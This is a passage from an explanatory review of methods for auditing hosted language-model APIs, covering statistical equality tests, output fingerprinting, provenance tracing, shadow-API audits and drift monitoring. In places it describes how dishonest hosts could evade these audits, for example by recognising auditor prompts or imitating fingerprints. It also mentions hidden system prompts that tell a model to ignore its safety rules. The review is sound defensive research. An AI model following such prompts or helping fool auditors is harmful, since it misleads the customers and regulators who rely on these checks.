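A host might send only some requests to a cheaper model, so Zhu and colleagues measured the test's power for every share of substituted requests from none to all, and averaged the results. A perfect test would score close to 1, while one that could not detect the substitute at all would score about 0.05 from false alarms alone. They gave the MMD test the same budget of 100 API requests, with 10 completions for each of 10 prompts.

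| Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The rank test was better than the MMD test at detecting 4-bit copies, though the difference was tiny for Llama. But the MMD test did better on the 4-bit Gemma when the prompts were programming tasks. Neither test was much use for detecting 8-bit copies.

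Harmful changes were easier to detect. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Mistral on 500 examples of either harmless instructions or harmful questions and answers. The rank test detected a change within the first pass through the examples and had more power than the MMD test throughout. It also did better when the host had substituted a completely different model. When hidden system prompts told the model to ignore its safety rules, the rank test scored between 0.86 and 0.90, and the MMD test between 0.75 and 0.82.

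The comparison isn't entirely even, because the rank test also used 10,000 completions from the reference model and that model's token probabilities. But this extra information doesn't explain all of the rank test's advantage. Zhu and colleagues also ran an older method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, on the same scores pooled across prompts, and it was worse than the rank test at detecting each quantized copy.

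#### Why its queries are harder to single out

A dishonest host could try to recognise an auditor's prompts and answer them with the genuine model. Gao and colleagues' method makes this fairly easy, because the auditor sends the same unusual instruction, to continue a fragment of Wikipedia, about ten times. The rank test can use ordinary questions. Zhu and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and sent each one once, so the host has no repeats to look for. They did not test the method against a host that knows exactly how it works. Such a host might, for example, route any prompt likely to produce an unusual rank to the genuine model.

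### What a rejection means

A rejection shows that the two distributions differ, but the cause may be fraud, a bug or a setting that the tester got wrong.

Even a missing space can make a test reject an API. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's hosting service, the MMD test rejected it every time, but the rank test rejected it only 19% of the time. The service was omitting the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character by one position, so the MMD test's Hamming kernel found few matches. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

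A common cause of divergence is the chat template, the text and markers that software wraps around a conversation before the model reads it. Karvonen and colleagues found that Cerebras and DeepInfra used an old Llama template with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of their divergence. The standard template for Llama 3.1 inserts the current date, but Gao and colleagues found from the hosts' reported input token counts that the hosts were leaving it out. They changed their own template to match, since the difference might otherwise have made honest hosts fail the test.

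Hosts can also add a system prompt that the customer never sees. In an experiment from *AgentProv* (2026), cited by Parikh, an added prompt made the MMD test reject genuine models 67% of the time, and the rank test 53%. *AgentProv* also describes a way to find such prompts. The tester applies the official template to a message, counts the tokens and compares the total with the number the host reports. Extra tokens in the host's count suggest that it has added text. In a scan of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, 44% did not match the official template.

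The MMD test almost always rejects the correct model if the host uses a temperature of 0.5 or 1.5 when the tester asked for 1. Hosts also choose different reasoning settings. Parikh found that DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned on nearly every request at 11 of 15 endpoints, on none at three, and on 38% of requests at the remaining one.

*CertClaim* (2026) criticises both tests for comparing the API with the reference model in only one configuration, which makes an honest host's change of setup look like a substitution. A tester can reduce this problem by running the reference model in every acceptable configuration and rejecting the API only if it differs from all of them. Gao and colleagues did this with two levels of precision, and their test lost some statistical power as a result.

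Before accusing a host, a tester should set the temperature and reasoning level explicitly, check the raw text for formatting differences, and compare the token counts. It also helps to test other hosts of the same model, because if they all fail in the same way, the fault is probably in the tester's own reference copy.

### Tests by the developers of open models

Developers who publish their weights also have a reason to check the hosts, because customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. The best-known example is Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models. Its first verifier, for Kimi K2, tested tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to run a search or edit a file. Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts' results in these tests were only 61–72% similar to the reference.

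EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes another implementation of the test. The software sends the host 2,000 saved conversations, half of Moonshot's full set, and records whether the model calls a tool in each one. It then compares these decisions with those of Moonshot's own API and checks that each call follows the required format.

The similarity figure is an F1 score, which falls when the host misses calls or makes extra ones. Suppose Moonshot's API calls a tool in 500 of 1,000 conversations, and the host calls one in 450 of those 500 and in 100 others. The F1 score is twice the number of shared calls divided by the two APIs' combined total, or 900/1,050, which is about 86%. Moonshot's API would not score 100% against itself on a second run, because its answers also vary randomly. A host's score is hard to judge without that comparison.

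Low scores can have innocent causes. An engineer who ran the verifier on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, tried to match the nearly perfect results of Moonshot's API. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises users to download a version of Kimi K2 with an updated chat template. A host using the older files could have scored badly while serving exactly the weights it downloaded from Moonshot.

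Moonshot later released a broader tool, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, along with its model K2.6. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, users had been reporting strange benchmark scores since the release of an earlier model, K2 Thinking. Many of these scores came from wrong sampling settings. Moonshot then compared its own API with other companies' and found widespread differences.

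The new tool first checks that the host enforces the right settings, such as a temperature of 1.0, then runs five benchmarks that each stress a different part of the serving stack. A five-minute test of reading text in images catches basic faults in image handling. Hard math problems, with answers of up to 98,304 tokens, expose memory bugs and quantization damage that would not show up in short answers. The others cover harder image questions, tool calls and programming. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics chips each, so it is far more expensive than a statistical test that costs a few cents.

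Customers can learn from a benchmark, but not from an MMD, whether the host's version does the work as well as it should. But a matching score doesn't prove that the model is the same, and a host could prepare for questions that Moonshot has published. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it is grading its competitors. Others can check its grades by running the published scripts, except for the programming test, which Moonshot has not released. The company has promised a public leaderboard, and it gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix faults before customers use them.

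### Closed models

All of these tests need a trusted copy of the model. Outsiders have no such copy of closed models like GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, so they cannot use these tests to check what the developer's own API serves. They cannot run the rank test at all, because it needs the reference model's probabilities for every token.

A tester can still check a reseller of a closed model using the developer's API as the reference. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, do this with five prompts that ask the model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. They collect 1,000 reference answers to each prompt and 50 answers from the reseller. They compare how often each option appears for each prompt and combine the five results into one p-value. For the four models whose costs they analysed, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6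 Sol, the test reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, after a one-time cost of at most $0.96 for the reference answers.

This method is just as sensitive to settings. When Miao and colleagues used the right model but added style or format instructions, DeepSeek's Flash model passed at most 1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt.

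The reference answers can also go out of date. If the developer changes its model after the tester has saved them, an honest reseller will fail the test until the tester collects new ones. If the tester collects the reference answers and the reseller's answers on the same day, a change by the developer will affect both equally, and only a comparison with older answers could reveal it.

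## Identifying an unknown model by its answers

Comparing an API with a reference copy can show that the API is not serving the model its provider names, but not which model it is serving instead. Some providers don't name a model at all. In either case, a tester can look for a fingerprint, a pattern in a model's outputs that is stable and distinctive enough to identify it.

To check whether a model is X, a tester needs answers from a trusted copy of X, plus answers from some other models to learn how much a wrong model's answers usually differ from X's. To find out which known model is answering, the tester needs answers from every candidate. A method that picks the closest match always returns a model, even if the right one isn't among the candidates, so it also needs a cut-off for rejecting them all.

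The hardest question is whether a model descends from X, meaning that somebody made it by training X further. To answer it, the tester needs X, some unrelated models, and some models that closely resemble X but don't descend from it. Otherwise the tester can't tell inheritance from resemblance.

### Asking the model its name

On 20 August 2026 a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter without a developer's name. *Ox Alpha is GLM*, a post by the search marketing firm DEJAN, describes asking the model to count the words in "the previous message". That message was the hidden system prompt, and the model copied it out in its reasoning. The prompt instructed the model to identify itself only as "ox-alpha", from an undisclosed organisation. A dishonest reseller could just as easily write a system prompt instructing a model to identify itself as a famous one.

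A model without such an instruction may also give the wrong name, because the name it gives comes from its training text. If that text includes many conversations with ChatGPT, the model may identify itself as ChatGPT.

The name a model gives itself can still be a useful lead. When a model called Pony Alpha appeared in February 2026, people guessed that it was a new DeepSeek, Grok or Claude. According to *GLM-5*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Pony Alpha called itself GLM under certain prompts, which is the name of the Chinese company Zhipu's model family. It turned out to be an early version of GLM-5.

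For Ox Alpha, users relied on other clues. *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, reported that most of them suspected GLM because of the model's tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), its error messages and some of its writing habits. DEJAN also ran a test with a file compression program, which pointed to GLM too. Such programs store repeated patterns only once, so two texts with similar wording shrink more when compressed together.

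The clues did not convince everyone. *Хто стоїть за новою ШІ «стелс-моделлю» Ox Alpha* (Сизов, 2026) reported on 26 August that some people now suspected an unreleased Microsoft model. The next day Zhipu settled the question in favour of the first guess by confirming that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026).

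*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested and rejected the idea of identifying a model's family by how many tokens an API counts in a given text. The idea is plausible because related models often share a tokenizer.

### Questions chosen to tell models apart

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese developed an early systematic method in *LLMmap* (2024). The method is active, meaning that the tester chooses the questions. They chose eight questions that different models answer differently. Software converts each question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A neural network trained on known models condenses these lists into one fingerprint, and the tester looks for the closest fingerprint in the library. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, credits the method with identifying 42 model versions.

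LLMmap is much less reliable on modified models. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) applied it to 22 models derived from known parents. LLMmap ranked the right parent first for five of them and in the top three for 11. Bruckner adds that a dishonest provider could easily recognize LLMmap's unusual questions.

### One-word answers

Bruckner's own method uses questions that anybody might ask, such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ from model to model. In 30 tries, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53, while GPT-4o's answers were spread over 42, 37 and 57.

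In the full set of ten tasks, Bruckner asks the model for a random number up to 100, another up to 10, a letter, a word, a colour, an animal, a city, a coin flip, and its favourite number and colour. Each task comes in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which makes 40 prompts. Bruckner sent each prompt 30 times at temperature 1 (15 times for the most expensive models) to 165 models on OpenRouter. Including a few extra runs at temperature zero, the experiment produced 326,047 responses and cost $34.44.

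#### Measuring the difference

Bruckner compares two models' answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). If *P* and *Q* are the two distributions of answers to a prompt, and *M* is the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ *P*(*y*) log₂[*P*(*y*)/*M*(*y*)] + ½ Σ *Q*(*y*) log₂[*Q*(*y*)/*M*(*y*)]

where each sum runs over all the possible answers *y*. The result is the amount of information, in bits, that one answer gives on average about which of the two models wrote it, if both were equally likely beforehand. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the models never give the same answer.

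In the earlier colour example, the reference model answers "blue" 90% of the time and the API 60%, and all their other answers are "green". The average distribution is 75% blue and 25% green. The first sum is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.75) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or about 0.105. The second is 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.75) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25), or about 0.078. Their average is about 0.09 bits. A single answer therefore gives the tester little evidence about which model wrote it, so the tester needs many answers.

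Bruckner split each model's answers into two halves to see how large a gap chance produces. The median JSD between the halves was 0.075 on a single prompt, so a gap of 0.09 on one prompt could easily be noise. Using all 40 prompts makes the comparison much more reliable. The average JSD over the 40 was typically 0.140 for two halves from the same model and 0.463 for two different models.

#### Error rates

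The tester accepts that an endpoint serves the named model if the average JSD is below a threshold. A lower threshold catches more wrong models but also rejects more right ones. Bruckner reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally likely. It was 7.3% with all 40 prompts, 9.5% with 16, 10.6% with eight and 23.3% with one. An audit with 16 prompts and 15 answers to each takes 240 requests and costs a few cents at most.

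An error rate of 7.3% is too high to justify an accusation. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 endpoints serve the wrong model. The test would flag about 46 of them, but also about 69 of the other 950, so only 40% of the flagged endpoints would actually be serving the wrong model. The test is better suited to choosing endpoints for closer inspection.

The real error rate could also be higher, because Bruckner compared each model with all the others, most of which are unrelated to it. A provider that wants to save money may well substitute a smaller or older model from the same family, which is harder to tell apart from the original. Models from the same family tend to have similar fingerprints. For 59.5% of the models, the closest other model belonged to the same family, compared with 18.4% by chance. A tester who guesses an unknown model's family from its nearest neighbour will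 therefore be wrong about four times in ten.

The most striking match was between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, and an open Qwen model. Their average JSD was 0.141, about the same as between two batches of answers from one model. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding and does not accuse Writer of fraud. Related models can also fail to match. Nvidia made one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but the model's answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama, apparently because further training had erased the inherited patterns.

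#### Hosts, system prompts and quantization

The fingerprint stays partly the same when a different company hosts the model. For models that more than one company served, the median JSD between hosts was 0.227, well below the figure for different models. But for ten of the 34 pairs of hosts, the JSD was higher than for the most similar 5% of different-model pairs. Even GPT-4 had a JSD of 0.392 between Microsoft's Azure and OpenAI's own API. Checking an honest host against a reference from another host can therefore wrongly suggest that it is serving a different model.

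Bruckner used the same system prompt for every request, asking for a one-word answer, so the results don't show whether the method still works when a host secretly adds its own instructions. It may not, because a genuine DeepSeek model almost always failed a similar test by Miao and colleagues when they added style or format instructions.

Bruckner argues that quantization should change the fingerprint because it shifts the probabilities that the prompts sample, but did not compare original and quantized copies. Other statistical tests often miss 8-bit copies, so a match on these prompts is not good evidence that a host is using full precision.

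Whether a fingerprint should change with such changes in the model's setup depends on its purpose. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) points out that most methods are meant to protect developers' intellectual property, so their designers try to keep the fingerprint the same when the prompt, sampling settings or precision change. A regulator may care about those changes, since the same weights can be safe with one system prompt and produce toxic text with another. *FLIPS* therefore proposes fingerprinting the whole configuration.

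Bruckner's method also excludes models that always reason before they answer, because their answers come from a different process. This rules out OpenAI's o-series and some flagship chat endpoints that used 40 to 60 tokens for a one-word answer, which suggests hidden reasoning.

#### Stale references and imitation

A fingerprint library, like the reference answers for checking resellers, goes out of date when developers update their models. Bruckner advises refreshing the library but did not measure how quickly fingerprints change over several months.

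A dishonest provider could also imitate a fingerprint. It could train a cheap model to say 42 as often as the expensive one does, or send every request for a random number to the genuine model. Bruckner replies that testers can keep rewording the questions, and that a model which gave the right distribution of answers to every everyday question would be nearly the same as the real one. The second point is true, but a dishonest provider only has to match the real model's answers to the kinds of question testers use, and a request for a random number is easy to recognise in any wording. Bruckner left an experiment with reworded prompts to future work.

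A model's knowledge should be harder to fake than its habits, because a cheaper model can't easily recall a figure it never learned. *KBF* (2026) tests how well a model recalls numbers near the limits of its knowledge, and compares the results with those from the developer's API. Auditing even GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67. On six reseller platforms, seven of 28 endpoints were inconsistent with the advertised model, which in most of those cases was an expensive proprietary one.

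### Tracing a model's descent

A company may build a product on somebody else's model and give it a new name. In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Kim and Lee studied whether an outsider can detect this without choosing the prompts or planting a fingerprint in advance. They tested 182 model variants from six families. Their method needs the API to return one logprob for each token. It scores whether one model descends from another by the gap between the probabilities the models assign to the same text.

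Kim and Lee measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen descendant scores higher than a randomly chosen non-descendant. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every descendant ranks above every non-descendant. Their method scored between 0.85 and 1.00, even though the non-descendants were hard to rule out because they came from the same family. At 0.85, it would misorder about 15 in every 100 pairs of a descendant and a non-descendant.

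The method could not identify which descendant an API was serving or reconstruct a family tree, and an adversarial system prompt could defeat it. It did not work without logprobs, though the text itself could still be compared when the prompts were known. Kim and Lee recommend treating the results as "triage, not as enforcement-grade proof". They also suggest requiring APIs to return one logprob per token, which would be a small burden. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, returns none.

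A tester with more access can try to reconstruct a model's family tree. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that the tester can submit any text and get the probability of every token in it. The method therefore suits someone choosing between downloadable models better than someone auditing a commercial API, which may return probabilities only for text the model has just written.

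*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* reports a way to detect from answers alone whether one model descends from another, tested on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Of the models it flagged as descendants, 90–95% were, and it found 80–90% of all the descendants. The method bases its threshold for suspicious similarity on how similar unrelated models are to each other. That is a sensible baseline for catching copies, but a model can be unusually similar to another without being its descendant.

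One reason is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The trained model can pick up the stronger model's phrases, the numbers it tends to choose and even its name without receiving any of its weights. For example, DeepSeek made its R1 distills by training Qwen and Llama models on answers from R1, so many of their habits come from R1 although their weights derive from other developers' models. Lecture slides from the USC INK Lab, a university research group, list telling distillation from fine-tuning as an open problem and include the warning that "Similarity is not provenance". The difference can matter legally because copying a model's weights and training on its answers may break different rules.

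A tester who can download the weights has better evidence than one using an API, which shows only the end of a model's calculations. *TokenPrint* (2026), for instance, records which words a model favours at four intermediate stages.

### The shadow API audit

Some resellers offer cheap access to frontier models in countries where the developers don't sell it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these services shadow APIs. The term covers only resellers that use their own account with the developer and don't publicly document where they send requests, so it excludes OpenRouter. The researchers found 17 such services, whose endpoints appeared in 187 academic papers. If a service swaps the model, papers that used it may report results for a model their authors never tested.

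Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three popular services that each offered the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 endpoints. Using LLMmap with an updated library, they found that 11 endpoints (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three (12.5%) matched the right model but were unusually far from its reference fingerprint.

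The researchers tested LLMmap on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three honest and three with a known swap. It wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed the swaps 5% of the time. If all 24 shadow endpoints had been honest, a 3% error rate would have produced about one failure, so chance can't explain the 11 failures.

The audit is weaker evidence about which models the services were using. Only four of the 11 failures matched another developer's model. The other seven matched a model related to the advertised one. Two of those seven were advertised as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini but matched the more expensive GPT-4o and GPT-5. A reseller has no obvious reason to give customers a better model than they paid for, so LLMmap may have confused the models in each pair. One DeepSeek-Chat endpoint matched an older version, but DeepSeek often changes the model behind that name,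 so the reseller or the library may just have been out of date.

LLMmap matched two services' GPT-5 endpoints to GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But the endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics test, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that so small a model should have done much worse. The endpoints were probably running something stronger, perhaps a model missing from LLMmap's library. A model equality test also found that both endpoints' answers differed from the official ones, so LLMmap's finding that they weren't running the official GPT-5 is more credible than its identification of GLM-4-9B.

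The evidence is stronger when separate tests agree. At two services, DeepSeek-Reasoner looked like DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without reasoning first. At one of them, DeepSeek-Reasoner's AIME score was also 39 percentage points below the official score, as one would expect if the reasoning had been switched off.

An endpoint can also pass the fingerprint test and still give much worse answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its own fingerprint at all three services, but on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the official API got 83.82% right and the three services about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model but cut its reasoning to save money.

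The 45.83% figure applies only to these three services. Zhang and colleagues did not test the other 14, and four of the 17 have since closed.

### Reflection 70B

In September 2024 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer presented Reflection 70B as the world's best open model. Independent tests of the downloadable weights were disappointing. Shumer blamed problems with the upload and gave some testers access to a private API, where the results were better. The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance* reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis could not confirm which model it had reached through that API. Users then found evidence that the API sometimes called Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

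gileneo, in *Report*, started a discussion on Hugging Face in which a commenter listed the evidence: the model's tokenisation, its handling of a particular tag, its leaked system message and answers that revealed it to be Claude. Tokenisation is the most interesting of these. If a tester limits a reply to ten tokens and asks for a long, unusual phrase, the place where the reply stops depends on how the model splits text. A Llama model trained on Claude's answers could learn to call itself Claude, but it would still split text like a Llama. Cut-offs that matched Claude's tokenizer would therefore be much better evidence than the name.

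Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied the training data and run the API, denied that the API had used Claude. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* says he could nevertheless reproduce some of the strange behaviour. The published weights could not settle the dispute because they didn't show what the private API had been running. Settling it would take server logs, or saved replies complete enough to compare with both models.

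### Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was different from the version it released for download. Meta had mentioned this in its announcement, but many people took the ranking to apply to the public model. LMArena later said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters.

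LMArena published many answers from the experimental version of Llama 4, so anyone could compare them with answers from the public version, whose weights could be downloaded. The experimental version's answers were noticeably longer and full of emojis. The public version ranked far lower when LMArena added it. A fingerprinting method that identified only the model family would have correctly labelled both versions as Llama 4 without distinguishing between them.

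## Detecting changes over time

A company can change a model without replacing it, and a fingerprint that correctly identifies the model may not reveal the change. Drift is a change over time in how the same endpoint answers the same prompts. Testers detect it by comparing the endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. This works on closed models, but only if somebody recorded answers before the change.

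### ChatGPT in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test they asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told the models to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average reply shrank from 821 characters to about four, because the June version skipped the reasoning and usually just answered "No".

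Many users already believed that GPT-4 had got worse, and they took the study as proof. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answers "prime" would score 100% and one that always answers "not prime" would score zero, though neither can tell whether a number is prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

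They distinguished a model's capability, what it can do given a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, what it does with a particular prompt. In their account, capabilities come from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat, while companies' regular fine-tuning can change behaviour a great deal. The study had measured a change in behaviour, and they saw no evidence in it of a loss of capability.

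Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to the test. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites the revised result, a fall from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on an even mix of primes and composites, so the June score fits the critique. The March score fits it less well, since 84% is too high for guessing. The choice of composites may explain the difference, because Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30, which left only hard ones.

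A change in behaviour can still break software that relies on a model. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the code inside the marks was correct, but software that passed the answers straight to another program would have failed even if it was.

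The study compared two dated snapshots that OpenAI was offering side by side, so it didn't test whether an endpoint had changed without notice. Testing that requires querying the same endpoint repeatedly, and running hundreds of long questions every hour is expensive.

### Tracking log probabilities

If an update raises the probability of a word from 50% to 51%, a tester who sees only the text needs about 39,000 answers from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A tester who has the logprobs can see the change directly, as a move from −0.693 to −0.673.

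Logprobs vary slightly with load and hardware even when the model has not changed, so *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) treats each logprob as a noisy measurement and compares averages.

Their monitor sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the logprobs of the most probable tokens (between 5 and 20 of them, depending on the provider). It repeats the request, perhaps ten times in each of the two periods under comparison. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the monitor gives it the lowest logprob on that list, since its true value can't be higher. It then averages each token's logprob within each period. If *a*<sub>*i*</sub> and *b*<sub>*i*</sub> are the two averages for token *i*, and there are *m* tokens, the distance between the periods is

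*S* = (1/*m*) Σ |*a*<sub>*i*</sub> − *b*<sub>*i*</sub>|

For example, if one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.58 and another's from −1.20 to −1.10, the distance is (0.08 + 0.10)/2 = 0.09. A permutation test, the same shuffling method as for the MMD, shows whether chance could explain a distance this large. If 3 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.09 or more, the p-value is 0.003.

A one-letter prompt is enough because fine-tuning and quantization usually change weights throughout the model, which shifts the probabilities even for unrelated prompts. The longest prompt Chauvin and colleagues tried, at 33 tokens, was only about one percentage point better than "x".

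#### How small a change it detects

To measure sensitivity, the researchers built the TinyChange benchmark. It makes 58 altered copies of a model by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them, with changes ranging from tiny to drastic. They applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and compared three methods by AUC, the measure Kim and Lee used. Here, the AUC is the chance that an altered copy appears further from the original than the original does from itself.

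| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD test on 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

At GPT-4.1's prices, logprob tracking cost about 1,000 times less than the MMD test, and it could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. It reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of the weights, while the MMD test did so only when half were deleted. The evidence that logprob tracking is more accurate than the algebra benchmark is weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper, because the two methods' uncertainty ranges overlap.

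All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a common kind of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Anthropic listed parameter-efficient fine-tuning among the possible mechanisms for Fable 5's hidden limits. In one small model, a single step of LoRA changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

#### What it found on live services

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of these changes affected models with published weights. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there may have been 35 separate events.

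No provider confirmed any of the 37 detected changes. Chauvin and colleagues had asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The detections are good evidence that outputs shifted, but nobody outside the companies knows why.

The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. In 2025 only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned logprobs. A provider that recognised the one-letter prompt could keep answering it with the old model.

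### Prompts on which a model is undecided

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) got similar sensitivity from text alone in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. Their method, B3IT, uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely.

The model gives every token a raw score, which software turns into a probability. If two tokens are far ahead of the rest, and the first one's score is higher by *d*, then at temperature *T* the first token's probability is

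1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*d*/*T*</sup>)

When the tokens are tied, *d* is zero and each appears half the time. Suppose a tiny change to the model raises *d* to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the first token's probability becomes 50.25%, which is almost impossible to notice. At a temperature of 0.01 it becomes 73%, and at 0.001 it is above 99.99%, so a prompt that used to produce both tokens now almost always produces the first.

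On an ordinary prompt, low temperature instead makes small changes harder to detect. If the first token leads by 1, it wins practically every time at a temperature of 0.01, and increasing its lead to 1.01 makes no visible difference. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become undetectable on prompts with one clear winner and increasingly easy to detect on nearly all prompts with a tie.

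In theory, exact ties should almost never happen, but they do in practice because computers round the scores and because of the same random variation that affects logprobs. The tester finds them by sending short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping any that produce more than one answer. Finding one took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial endpoints tested. The tester has to search again for each model, because a border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for another.

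The tester then collects 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs, and later checks the endpoint by collecting three new answers to each. On altered models from TinyChange, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 for a year of hourly checks. The best earlier text-only method, an MMD test at temperature zero, reached 0.88 at a cost of $67.

In a search of 131 live endpoints, up to 78% had at least one border input. In a separate trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Company records support one of them. According to Together AI's changelog, on 29 January the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Checking these endpoints hourly would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

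B3IT works poorly if the provider hides the start of the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token. It also needs a low temperature. GPT-6 Astra offers no logprobs and no temperature setting, so neither of these methods suits it.

### False alarms and repeated tests

A false alarm rate that is reasonable for one test is far too high for a monitor that runs thousands of tests. Testing 100 endpoints every hour means 2,400 tests a day. At a false alarm rate of 1% per test, about 24 of them will raise an alarm every day even if no provider changes anything. To average one false alarm in a 30-day month, which has 72,000 tests, the tester needs a rate of 1/72,000 per test, or about 0.000014.

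A threshold that strict also requires a minimum number of replies. With nine from each period, there are 48,620 ways to split the 18 replies into two groups of nine. Swapping the groups gives the same distance, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/48,620, or about 0.00004. That is still too large to trigger the alarm, so the test needs at least ten replies from each period.

The tester can instead keep the 1% threshold and confirm each alarm with fresh answers. If an alarm counts only when two further tests also reject, and the three tests are independent, false alarms fall from 24 a day to 24 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0024 a day, or about one every 14 months. This adds few queries, because the tester runs the extra tests only after an alarm. But if all three tests use the same reference answers, and those are unusual, the error will repeat, so it is safer to hold back some of the reference answers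 for the confirmation.

The reference answers should also come from many days. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had several chatbots score the same items twice a day. For every model, scores differed more between consecutive days than within the same day. The chatbots could search the web, so the news may have caused some of the difference. A tester who measured normal variation in a single afternoon would underestimate it and get false alarms on later days.

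The logprob tracking study used a much stricter rule for live data than in the laboratory, reporting a change only if the distance was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above 1.0. A shift of 1.0 in a logprob makes a token about 2.7 times more or less likely, so this rule would miss many of the small changes that the method can detect on TinyChange. The study found no changes at OpenAI in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring across 19 endpoints. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.43 large changes per endpoint per year, but this result provides little evidence about small ones.

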